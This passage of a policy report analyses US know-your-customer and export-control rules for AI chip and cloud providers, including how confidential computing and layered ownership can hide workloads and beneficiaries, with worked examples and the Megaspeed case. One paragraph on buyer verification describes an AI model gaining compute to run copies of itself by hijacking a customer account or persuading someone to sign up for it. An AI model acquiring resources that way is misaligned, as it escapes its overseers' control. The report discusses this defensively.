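| Estimated number of calculations | The customer's statement, compared with the provider's usage records |
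| Measures to protect the trained model from theft | The customer's statement |
| Security breaches involving models in the past four years | The customer's statement |

A provider could complete this form if the customer cooperated. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which suggests it didn't expect providers to analyze their customers' code. But the provider would have to certify that the report was true, and it would rely almost entirely on the customer for the last two items, even without a TEE.

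Deciding when a provider must report is harder. Under the proposal, knowledge includes certainty that something is happening, but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". The government can infer this awareness if a provider consciously disregards facts it has or willfully avoids learning them. The law firm Gibson Dunn calls the second case willful blindness in *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. The Commerce Department took this standard from its export regulations.

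To meet this duty, the provider needs to know what workload the chips are running, which it cannot learn from the Singapore company's identity papers. Even if the provider knows the customer is training a model, it may not know whether that model meets the technical conditions.

A provider can still acquire this knowledge without inspecting code or data. In one of the department's examples, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a model on a US provider's computers, and the provider learns from the agreement that the model's specifications meet the conditions. In another, a US company invests in a foreign company partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to believe that the recipient will use them to train such a model.

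A third example is harder to apply to confidential computing. A US company agrees to train a model for a foreign client, and the planned model falls outside the reporting rule. During training, changes in the procedure or new insights into the model's abilities give the company reason to believe that the model will meet the rule's conditions, so the company must report it. The US company can see the results because it is doing the training. A provider that only rents out the chips would not see such changes inside a TEE, so it would need a contract requiring the customer to report them.

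The proposal set no separate test for confidential computing, so it is unclear what would count as willful avoidance. A provider that offers a TEE to all its customers for ordinary security reasons could reasonably argue that it was not avoiding facts about any one of them. That argument would be much weaker if a salesperson recommended a TEE specifically to keep the provider from learning about a training run. A provider might also be accused of willful avoidance if it saw 10,000 chips working together for a month and asked no questions, because the size of the order and the traffic between the computers could already make large-scale training highly probable.

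The annual certification would also require providers to describe the tools and procedures they used to detect reportable training runs. A provider could ask customers about their plans before opening an account, then compare the answers with measurements of the cluster. The comparison would give the provider a defensible basis for deciding whether to report, although a customer could lie about details the measurements do not reveal. The department said that failing to report a transaction the provider knew or should have known about would be a violation. Intentional violations could lead to criminal penalties, while unintentional ones would more likely lead to civil penalties.

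The proposal was unclear about American companies acting for foreign clients. Its reporting section covers transactions "for, or on behalf of" a foreign person. Its identification section excludes accounts from the rules once the provider has verified that the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. If a US company with only American owners rented chips to train a model for a foreign client, the reporting section would seem to require a report, but the identification section would seem to excuse the provider from making one. A provider with access to the workload might still not know about the foreign client, because a model's code and data don't necessarily reveal who commissioned it.

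### What happened to the proposal

The Commerce Department accepted comments on the proposed rule until April 29, 2024, and expected to give providers up to a year to comply after it published a final rule. It appears not to have published one. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in an unofficial index of federal rules, showed no matching final rule in February 2026. This is weak evidence, because the index had not retrieved the proposal's text. The entry also does not establish whether the department withdrew the proposal or left it pending, but a proposed rule does not bind providers in either case.

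The proposal implemented two executive orders, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The customer identification program and the special measures came from Trump's 2021 order. The training report and the specific duties for foreign resellers came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025.

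The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the training report, but it did not by itself withdraw the proposal or cancel the 2021 order. Four days earlier, the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) had cited the 2021 order as part of the continuing national emergency over cyberattacks. The proposal also lists the 2021 order, but not Biden's, among the legal authorities for its new regulations.

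The department could still use the 2021 order to require identity checks. It could probably keep some duties for foreign resellers too, since the order calls for verifying the identity of sub-lessees, people who rent from another customer. The order provides much less support for the training report, which is the duty hardest to reconcile with confidential computing. The revocation therefore weakened the basis for that report but left most of the support for identity checks in place.

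### Training for companies in embargoed countries

US officials continued to use export controls to address foreign access to AI chips. In May 2025, Commerce Department guidance treated training AI models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries as a warning sign. A warning sign is a reason to ask more questions before going ahead with a transaction, but it does not show that the transaction is illegal.

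A provider can follow part of this guidance by checking where a customer and its parent company are headquartered. It must also find out whether the customer is training a model and for whom. If the Singapore company openly says it is a subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer, the provider has reason to ask about the company's plans, whether or not the workload is confidential. If the company hides its Chinese client and says it is training a model for itself, checking who owns the company will not reveal the arrangement.

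### Conditions on chip exports to China from January 2026

On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department eased its policy on selling certain AI chips to China and Macau. It began reviewing license applications case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The new policy covers chips such as NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing power, below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit.

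To benefit from this policy, the exporter must meet several conditions. For example, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, and the total computing power of the product sent to China and Macau cannot exceed half the amount shipped to US customers for use in the United States. If the buyer is itself a compute provider, other conditions cover the people who will use the chips over the internet.

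The buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The exporter submits the buyer's description of these procedures with the license application. The rule does not define "rigorous" and, unlike the 2024 proposal, sets no minimum list of customer details, ownership threshold or record-keeping period. BIS can judge the procedures when it decides on the license, and says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the exporter's certification.

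The procedures must keep out military and military-intelligence users and companies on certain US restriction lists. A buyer can check for them by name without seeing their workloads. The procedures must also prevent prohibited uses, including work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. A university with no known military connections could pass an identity check and then use the chips for weapons research. The data center operator might suspect this from the university's public work or a tip, but could not check the calculations if the university used the H200's confidential mode.

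The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The list covers users located in these places and companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are there. If a data center in Shanghai planned to rent chips to a Beijing start-up and to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, both customers would be on the list. An independent German customer would not, though the data center would still have to screen it for prohibited users and uses.

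A buyer can compile this list from contracts and ownership records, even if every customer uses a TEE. The list is less useful if a customer lets an unlisted company use its account, or if customers change after BIS issues the license. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, although an individual license could impose one.

Two further conditions apply to what customers produce with the chips. When the buyer or another user of the chips provides infrastructure as a service, the exporter must verify that this provider:

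- will not transfer model weights trained on the chips to an end user that the license application did not disclose, unless BIS authorizes it
- will not directly or indirectly give a prohibited party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips

These conditions are much harder to monitor than a list of names. The Beijing start-up could train a model inside a TEE and send the encrypted weights to a company outside the data center. The operator might see a large file leave but could not tell whether it contained model weights, a backup or ordinary business data. The start-up could also keep the weights where they are and let a prohibited company use the model through a website. The operator would see network traffic but might not know who was sending the requests.

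The data center operator can promise not to transfer any weights it controls, and its contracts can require customers to promise the same. It cannot independently confirm that a customer with a confidential workload is complying. It would need evidence from the customer, such as an attestation that the approved software restricts exports of the model. However, a standard attestation only identifies the software that started. Without confidential computing, the operator would have more opportunity to investigate, but it still could not see what happened to the weights once the customer had copied them elsewhere.

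The January rule also kept a stricter policy for Chinese companies outside China. BIS continued to presume that it would refuse exports to a company in Malaysia, for instance, if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The chips' location alone therefore did not determine which policy applied.

### Headquarters and ultimate parents

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued further guidance on companies headquartered in restricted countries. As part of the identity check, a provider can look up where a customer and its parent companies are headquartered, though this may take longer if the ownership chain passes through several countries.

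A bank-style ownership check may not be enough to establish where a customer's parent company is headquartered, because it looks for individual owners. The Singapore company might belong entirely to a firm in Shenzhen with thousands of small shareholders. No individual would own 25 percent, so the provider might record only the people who control the customer, some of whom might live in Singapore. The provider would have to trace ownership through the chain of companies to find the parent in Shenzhen.

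## The November 2026 rule on remote access and hidden workloads

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring export licenses for AI chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Whether a provider needs a license usually depends on who its customer is, and the provider can check this without seeing the workload. The contents of the workload matter when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company, or when a Chinese company claims an exemption for software that recommends products or content.

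### Which chips need a license

The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), adds section 744.24 to the US export regulations. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. A restricted-country company is one that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review's analysis of the rule, *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

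The requirement also applies to anyone who moves chips between foreign countries or transfers them within one. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small amount of US content, but that exemption does not apply here, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies therefore cannot avoid the rule by buying servers assembled abroad. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no license exceptions apply.

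BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones, because companies from restricted countries already needed a license to obtain the chips themselves. It fears that models trained or run on rented chips could help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The rule covers both training models and running finished ones, so a provider renting chips to a Chinese company doesn't have to determine which the company is doing. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to do so.

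A separate license requirement covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to prohibited users. WilmerHale notes that this requirement applies however the buyer uses the chips. Recipients headquartered in the US or with a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A Singaporean provider may therefore need a license for its chips even if none of its customers has any connection with China.

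### Converting the threshold into chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. National Law Review gives a TPP of 15,832 for NVIDIA's H100 and H200, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

Each of these chips has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer with 757 of them has access to 11,984,824 TPP. One more chip brings the total to 12,000,656, just over the 12,000,000 threshold. BIS did not convert the threshold into hardware, so the estimates in this table are National Law Review's.

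| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is well below the thousands or tens of thousands of chips that a leading model requires. It is also less than half the 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year that exporters could have shipped without a license under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, an amount the White House described as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. If BIS leaves the threshold unchanged, smaller groups of chips will reach it with each faster generation.

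TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the length of the rental does not affect the total. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend has access to 15,832,000 TPP, above the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years has 11,082,400, below it. The provider can calculate both totals from the type and number of chips on the invoice, even if the customer uses a TEE.

### Counting across customers and sites

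It is less clear whether a provider has to add its restricted-country customers together. WilmerHale says the count covers the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a combined total, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power provided to a single company. If two Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s from the same data center, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have access to 15,832,000 TPP. A cautious provider would add them up. Morrison Foerster says companies should consider submitting comments to BIS on the method of aggregation.

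The count also includes "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital or physical. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Frankfurt and 400 in Oslo from one provider. Each site supplies 6,332,800 TPP, but if the provider runs the sites as a single pool, the total of 12,665,600 TPP exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves restricted-country companies from the rest.

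A customer could instead rent 400 chips from each of two unrelated providers and connect the two groups with its own software. This arrangement might count because the definition includes digital links, but the providers could easily miss it. Each would see only its own invoices and have no obvious reason to treat the other's data center as linked. Neither would know whether the encrypted traffic leaving its site belonged to a shared workload.

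### What chip sellers have to find out

Under a note to section 744.24, a chip seller is expected to obtain information from the foreign data center about the center's know-your-customer checks, and to be able to provide it to BIS. These checks must cover whether persons in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

This question is broader than the test for a license. If an investor in Shanghai owns 10 percent of a Singaporean company, the data center should find and report this, but that stake alone does not make the investor the company's ultimate parent. BIS wants to prevent companies from avoiding the control through restructurings or spinoffs, according to the rule's preamble as quoted in National Law Review. The law firm Holland & Knight writes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that the note may expand the meaning of "ultimate parent"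 to include control as well as ownership.

A seller needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that, as in other export rules, this includes awareness that the use is highly probable. If a data center cannot or will not provide enough information to verify compliance, the seller must presume that it has this knowledge. The seller can overcome the presumption by resolving the doubt before it ships the chips, for example by obtaining the missing ownership records from another source.

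The seller makes these inquiries before delivery, when the new chips are not yet running anything that a TEE could hide. It relies on the data center's contracts, customer records and plans, which a data center with good records can supply whether or not it offers confidential computing. Hidden workloads become a problem later, when a customer changes what it does with chips already running.

### Existing customers and changes of use

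Chips can become subject to the license requirement without moving. Suppose a Norwegian data center buys chips for local customers and a year later starts renting 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a transfer within Norway, so the operator needs a license. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it.

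When a seller ships chips without a license, it must tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require one. It must also tell the recipient to follow the export regulations' know-your-customer guidance, according to National Law Review. The data center therefore has to keep checking its customers after the seller finishes its own inquiries.

Data centers that were already providing significant computing power to restricted-country companies when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so they have to allow BIS time to decide. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, so a data center may have to apply before it knows whether BIS will change the threshold.

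The consequences of missing the deadline are vague. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that data centers without a license will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the license would lift. The rule also does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS appears to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

BIS also reinterpreted an older control, section 744.23, which requires a license to export advanced chips "for" a restricted-country company. BIS now says the requirement has always covered exports to a data center where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the total computing power. A data center that has 100 H100s and rents 60 to a Chinese company is far below 12,000,000 TPP but exceeds the 50 percent limit. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that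 violated this control to disclose the violation voluntarily.

### Data centers inside the United States

Section 744.24 does not cover computing power rented from data centers in the United States. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review points out that a chip installed in a US facility has not been exported. The rule also refers to foreign data centers, and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes it as a control on operators of chips outside the United States.

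A Chinese company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering this license requirement, while the same order in Germany would trigger it. The 2024 proposal would have required the Virginia provider to verify the company's identity, but it was never binding. WilmerHale finds no exception in the rule for foreign data centers that US-headquartered companies operate.

### Three customers with 1,000 chips each

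Suppose a German provider has 20,000 H200s and rents 1,000 of them to each of three customers, all of which run their workloads inside TEEs:

- the Irish subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen
- a Polish company that is secretly training a model for a developer in Beijing
- the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese online retailer, which says it uses the chips only to recommend products

Each has access to 15,832,000 TPP, about 32 percent above the threshold. None uses more than half of the data center's computing power.

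Ownership records identify the Irish subsidiary's parent in Shenzhen, and the provider's invoices show 1,000 chips. These records are enough to show that the provider needs a license, whether the subsidiary is training a language model or forecasting the weather. The provider cannot see which it is doing, but does not need to know, because the subsidiary does not claim the exemption for recommender systems.

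The TEE could still complicate the license application. BIS decides case by case and may ask what the chips are for. The provider could pass on the subsidiary's answer but could not confirm it. If BIS refused the license, the provider could cut the subsidiary's allocation to 757 chips, which would keep it below the threshold. That would not be enough if BIS added the Dutch retailer's chips to the total.

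The Polish company is harder to catch because its identity papers are genuine and its owners are Polish. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble extends the license requirement to data centers whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains or helps train models for a restricted-country company, or provides models to one. The requirement applies only if the exporter has reason to know about the arrangement. The rule can therefore cover the Polish company's work for Beijing, but the provider will not discover that work by checking where the company is headquartered.

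The provider may still find signs of the arrangement in its payment and login records. If a Chinese company pays, or most logins come from Beijing, the provider has reason to ask questions. But if the Polish company pays from its own account and its staff log in from Warsaw, the provider may find nothing unusual.

The TEE hides any project files that name the client, but such files may not exist, and the contract with the developer may not be on the rented servers. The provider could therefore miss the arrangement even without confidential computing.

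A deceived provider with no reason for suspicion probably lacks "knowledge" and would not need a license, but the developer in Beijing would still get its model. BIS can partly remedy this by notifying companies individually that they need a license to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. If US intelligence agencies learned about the arrangement, such a notice could alert the provider or its chip supplier to the fact that neither could find in its own records.

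Even an honest Polish company could be difficult to assess. Suppose it told the provider that it was using 600 of its 1,000 chips for the Beijing client and the rest for its own research. If BIS counted only the 600 chips, the total would be 9,499,200 TPP, below the threshold. The provider could not confirm the split, because it cannot tell which encrypted jobs belong to the client. Or the company might train a model for itself in the spring and supply it to a Chinese company in the autumn. The provider could not detect that later sale by measuring the training run.

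The Dutch subsidiary's ownership records show that it is a restricted-country company, so the provider needs a license unless the exemption applies. The exemption covers AI tools that a business designs and uses "exclusively" to choose which goods, services or content its users see, and in what order. They can base suggestions on users' behavior, past transactions or the items' features. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS. Whether the provider needs a license for this customer depends on what runs inside the TEE.

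The provider could check from outside whether the retailer's story is plausible. An online shop's recommender system would probably produce many short exchanges of data, with more of them during shopping hours. But training the recommender system may look like training a language model from outside. The word "exclusively" makes the check much harder, because a retailer that used the chips for recommendations all day and trained a language model on them at night would lose the exemption, even if most of its use was permitted.

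An innocent software update could have the same effect. WilmerHale explains that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The retailer could rank shoes under the exemption, but a new feature that wrote descriptions of them would appear to fall outside it. The retailer could add that feature inside the TEE without the provider seeing the change.

It is also unclear how much of the data center must meet the condition. WilmerHale says the exemption applies when the data center provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, while Holland & Knight refers to computing power provided exclusively for such systems. The German provider serves many kinds of customers, so it could not use the exemption if the condition applied to the whole data center, but it could if the condition applied only to the retailer's 1,000 chips. The second reading seems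 more sensible for an exemption meant for online shops and social media companies.

A TEE makes the most difference in the retailer's case. Without one, the provider could write a right of inspection into the contract and examine the retailer's software and logs. If the retailer uses a TEE, the provider has to rely on the retailer's statement and outside measurements unless the retailer supplies attested evidence of what ran. A cautious provider could refuse confidential mode to customers claiming the exemption, or apply for a license anyway.

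### Whether offering a TEE counts as self-blinding

The export regulations' know-your-customer guidance warns sellers not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would reach them in the normal course of business. For example, a company must not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. A company that deliberately avoids bad news cannot use its ignorance as a defense. Chip sellers must now direct data centers to the same guidance, so a data center that offers confidential computing has to consider whether it is self-blinding.

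Providers have a good argument that offering confidential computing does not by itself establish knowledge of a customer's unlawful use. They did not routinely read workloads before the technology existed, so it does not cut off information they normally received. The rule's note on knowledge specifically concerns a data center's customer checks and the ownership or control of its customers, all of which a provider can investigate without access to the workload. Hospitals and banks also have ordinary reasons for wanting the protection. If offering it were enough, a provider could be liable for an unlawful use it had no particular reason to suspect.

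The stricter reading rests on the wording of the presumption. As National Law Review quotes the note, the presumption applies to a data center that is "unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance with this end use control". For the Irish subsidiary, ownership records and invoices are sufficient. For the Dutch retailer, compliance depends on the retailer running only a recommender system. If the provider has only the retailer's word for that, BIS could say that the provider is unable to verify compliance. That inability would also result partly from the provider's decision to sell a service that prevents inspection.

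On this reading, if the data center could not verify the retailer's use, the chip seller would be presumed to know of a prohibited use when it shipped more chips for that customer. The seller might therefore demand that the data center restrict confidential mode, even if the data center was willing to accept the risk. A few large sellers could thus influence how providers around the world offer confidential computing, without a BIS rule on the subject.

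The wording gives some support to both readings, and the question is unsettled. Providers have a stronger argument when the result depends on who the customer is, because BIS described the ownership checks it expects and a TEE does not obstruct them. The stricter reading is more plausible when a provider relies on an exemption that concerns the workload. For a customer like the Polish company, much would depend on what the provider already knew. A provider that noticed payments from Beijing and then moved the customer into a TEE without asking about the payments would have a weak defense.

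Until BIS clarifies the matter, a provider can reduce its risk by asking large customers who they are working for and whether they will supply models to restricted-country companies. It can put the answers in the contract, require customers to report changes and record how it resolved any doubts. These steps would make it harder to argue that the provider chose not to know, though they would not prove what ran inside the TEE.

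### The dispute over legal authority

The rule may exceed the powers Congress has given BIS. US export law has traditionally controlled the movement of goods, software and technology, and BIS had earlier advised that the law did not cover computing services. WilmerHale says the rule appears to claim broader authority for the bureau under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, because it regulates how non-US companies provide a service as well as who receives the chips.

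BIS has tried to base the rule on the chips themselves. Section 744.24 requires a license to export a chip that the exporter knows will serve a prohibited use, which is a familiar kind of export control. This reasoning seems strongest for a new shipment to a data center that already has a large Chinese customer, because a chip crosses a border. It is harder to apply when the Norwegian data center changes customers a year after delivery. The chips stay in the same racks under the same owner, so BIS has to treat the change of use as a transfer.

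BIS also says the phrase "for an entity" in the older control has always covered some remote use, so companies may have been violating the rules since 2023 without realizing it. National Law Review calls this position retroactive and notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly say the phrase included renting out computing power. Morrison Foerster describes the bureau's claims about earlier data center arrangements as significant but contestable. A provider facing a penalty would have an obvious objection if it had relied on the earlier advice about computing services.

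The rule also has an unusual origin. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The outside authorship leaves some doubt about how BIS will interpret the rule's provisions, though it does not make the rule invalid.

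Congress could settle the question of authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would expand the 2018 law to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of cloud services to access technologies such as AI chips. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, which weakens its present claim that existing law is sufficient. The bill has had some support from both parties, but WilmerHale reported on November 18, 2026 that it had not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

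## How a provider can verify who the buyer is

Suppose a company registered in the Netherlands asks a German provider for 5,000 H200 chips for two years. The cluster has an aggregate TPP of 79,160,000, more than six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so the provider has to find out whether the company belongs to a group headquartered in a restricted country. The application gives a Dutch address and names two Dutch directors. It leaves out that 70 percent of the shares belong to a British Virgin Islands holding company owned by a manufacturer in Shenzhen. An investment fund owns another 20 percent and the founder owns 10 percent.

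### Checking the applicant

The provider starts by establishing that the company exists. Egan and Heim suggest asking for its proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number and articles of association, and for the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. These documents can expose an invented company, but a shell company, which has no real business of its own, can pass the check because it gets the same certificate of incorporation as any other company.

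The provider then compares the papers with the company registry. It should get the extract directly from the registry, since a customer can alter a copy. The comparison catches forged certificates, dissolved companies and signatories who have no authority to sign. But many registries publish what companies file without checking whether it is true, and some keep shareholders' names private. The Dutch registry can confirm that the applicant exists, but the provider will have to use another source to identify the owner of the holding company.

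For each beneficial owner, Egan and Heim would have the provider collect a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. The check can reveal an owner who hides behind a hired director, but it misses nominees, who secretly hold shares for someone else. It can also miss large owners further up the chain. If one person owns 30 percent of the Shenzhen manufacturer, which owns 70 percent of the applicant, her indirect share of the applicant is 21 percent, below the usual 25 percent threshold. Government databases may not supply the missing information. Egan and Heim expected that US companies would start reporting in January 2024 who controls them, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States.

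The provider has to trace the companies behind an applicant as well as the people. It asks for a chart of the whole group, obtains a registry extract for the company at each level, and looks for the applicant in the suspected parent's consolidated accounts, which cover a parent and its subsidiaries together. For example, these records may lead from an applicant in the Netherlands through a company in the British Virgin Islands to a parent in Shenzhen. These checks can fail to identify the real parent if a registry is closed, or if the parent exercises control through loans or private agreements instead of shares.

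The provider can search for these names on government lists of restricted parties. The US list of Specially Designated Nationals covers people and companies under financial sanctions. The Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified US goods, software or technology without a license. A search takes seconds and catches anyone who applies under a listed name, but it misses unlisted parties, including subsidiaries of listed companies. Search software also accepts near spellings, so a director with a common name may match someone else on a list. An employee then has to compare birth dates or addresses.

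A small company is unlikely to pay for 5,000 chips from its own revenue, so the provider asks where the money comes from. Egan and Heim would treat unclear funding as a sign of high risk, and suggest that a customer might have to explain it or lose access. If the Shenzhen manufacturer pays the deposit, the provider learns that the manufacturer has an interest in the cluster, even if the share register is incomplete. The provider misses a backer whose money reaches the applicant as an ordinary-looking loan or investment, because it sees only the account that pays its invoices.

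The provider also asks what the chips are for and whether anyone else will use them. A company with six employees and no product would struggle to explain an order of this size, but a customer with a plausible false story would pass. Egan and Heim would flag requests for much more compute than leading models typically need, and customers whose directors or senior managers are affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. Many honest researchers have such affiliations, so an affiliation justifies further questions but not an automatic refusal.

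A customer's ownership can change after the provider signs the contract. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that providers can verify users' identities continuously. A provider can repeat the checks when a customer has a new owner, director or source of payment, asks for more chips, or starts logging in from another country. Repeated screening also catches customers that a government adds to a restricted-party list during the contract. But if shares in a private holding company abroad change hands and nobody reports it, the provider may not find out for years.

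Egan and Heim think these checks could also help prevent an AI model from acquiring computing power for itself, for example to run more copies. A provider that rents only to verified legal entities would turn away a model with no company behind it. The check would not stop a model that took over an existing customer's account or persuaded someone to sign up on its behalf.

### How much ownership counts

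US export restrictions on a listed company traditionally did not cover its separate subsidiaries. BIS's Affiliates Rule, issued in September 2025, would extend them to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. According to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025), the Entity List and a related list of military end users name over 3,000 parties, and the rule would probably raise the number of restricted companies into the tens of thousands. According to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2025), BIS chose the 50 percent standard to match the Treasury Department's longstanding practice and so limit the extra work for businesses.

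Listed owners' stakes count together. In an example from National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026), two Entity List companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent meet the threshold. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of a Dubai firm, which owns half of a Turkish firm, the rule covers the Dubai firm and therefore the Turkish one, although the listed company's economic share in the Turkish firm is only 25 percent. If the listed company owned 49 percent of the Dubai firm, the rule would cover neither, even if the Dubai firm owned the Turkish one outright.

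The rule measures ownership, not control, so a listed company with a 40 percent stake might appoint most of a firm's board without bringing that firm under the rule. The rule also excludes US companies, whoever owns them. According to Mondaq, BIS advises exporters to investigate further when a firm shares board members with a listed company or shows other signs that the listed company controls it.

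BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule through January 10, 2027, extending a one-year suspension that was due to end on November 9, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the suspension to a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The law firm warns that BIS has not repealed the rule and can reinstate it without further notice, and says exporters still have a duty to look into ownership. BIS has not said whether it will change the rule before it takes effect.

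The rule governs exports, so it directly concerns the companies that ship chips to a data center. A provider can still use the same arithmetic to decide which customers to check more closely. The ownership tests in US banking and export rules each give a different result for the Dutch applicant.

| Test | Question | Result for the Dutch applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial ownership, as in banking | Which individuals own at least 25 percent, and who controls the company? | Possibly only a director |
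| Affiliates Rule | Do listed parties own at least 50 percent? | Yes, if the Shenzhen manufacturer is on a covered list |
| License test in the November 2026 rule | Where are the company and its ultimate parent headquartered? | Ultimate parent in Shenzhen, so a restricted-country company |
| Customer check in the November 2026 rule | Does anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control the company? | Yes |

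### The company that signs and the company that benefits

All these tests can fail if the formal owner is not the company that benefits. A possible example is Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore that US authorities have been investigating since 2024. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA chips, about 136,000 units, between 2023 and November 2025, according to Thairath Online, which cites customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed bought its chips instead of renting them, but its suppliers had to answer the same questions about ownership as a compute provider would.

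Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company. The parent sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Thairath Online reports, and in November 2023 that company sold it to a Singapore shell company with a Singaporean owner. From then on, a supplier who checked only the formal ownership would have found a Singaporean parent and a Singaporean beneficial owner.

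A search of the Entity List would have found nothing either until November 23, 2026, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed. NVIDIA had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier, in June 2025, after the department requested its sales records, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Other records gave more reason to ask questions. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment in June 2024 to Apex, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to company records obtained for The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026). When reporters visited the registered address of Megaspeed's owner, they found what appeared to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company, according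 to a Chinese version of the article in The Business Times, *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪* (2026). A source-of-funds check might also have turned up Apex, which was involved in some of Megaspeed's largest transactions. One entry in Megaspeed's records shows a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, according to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*.

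The deal records don't identify who used the computing capacity or show that any chips went to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Alibaba, whose subsidiary Apex was added to the Entity List on the same day, says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. A supplier could reasonably have refused to sell until Megaspeed explained its financing, but the records alone would not have justified accusing Megaspeed of smuggling.

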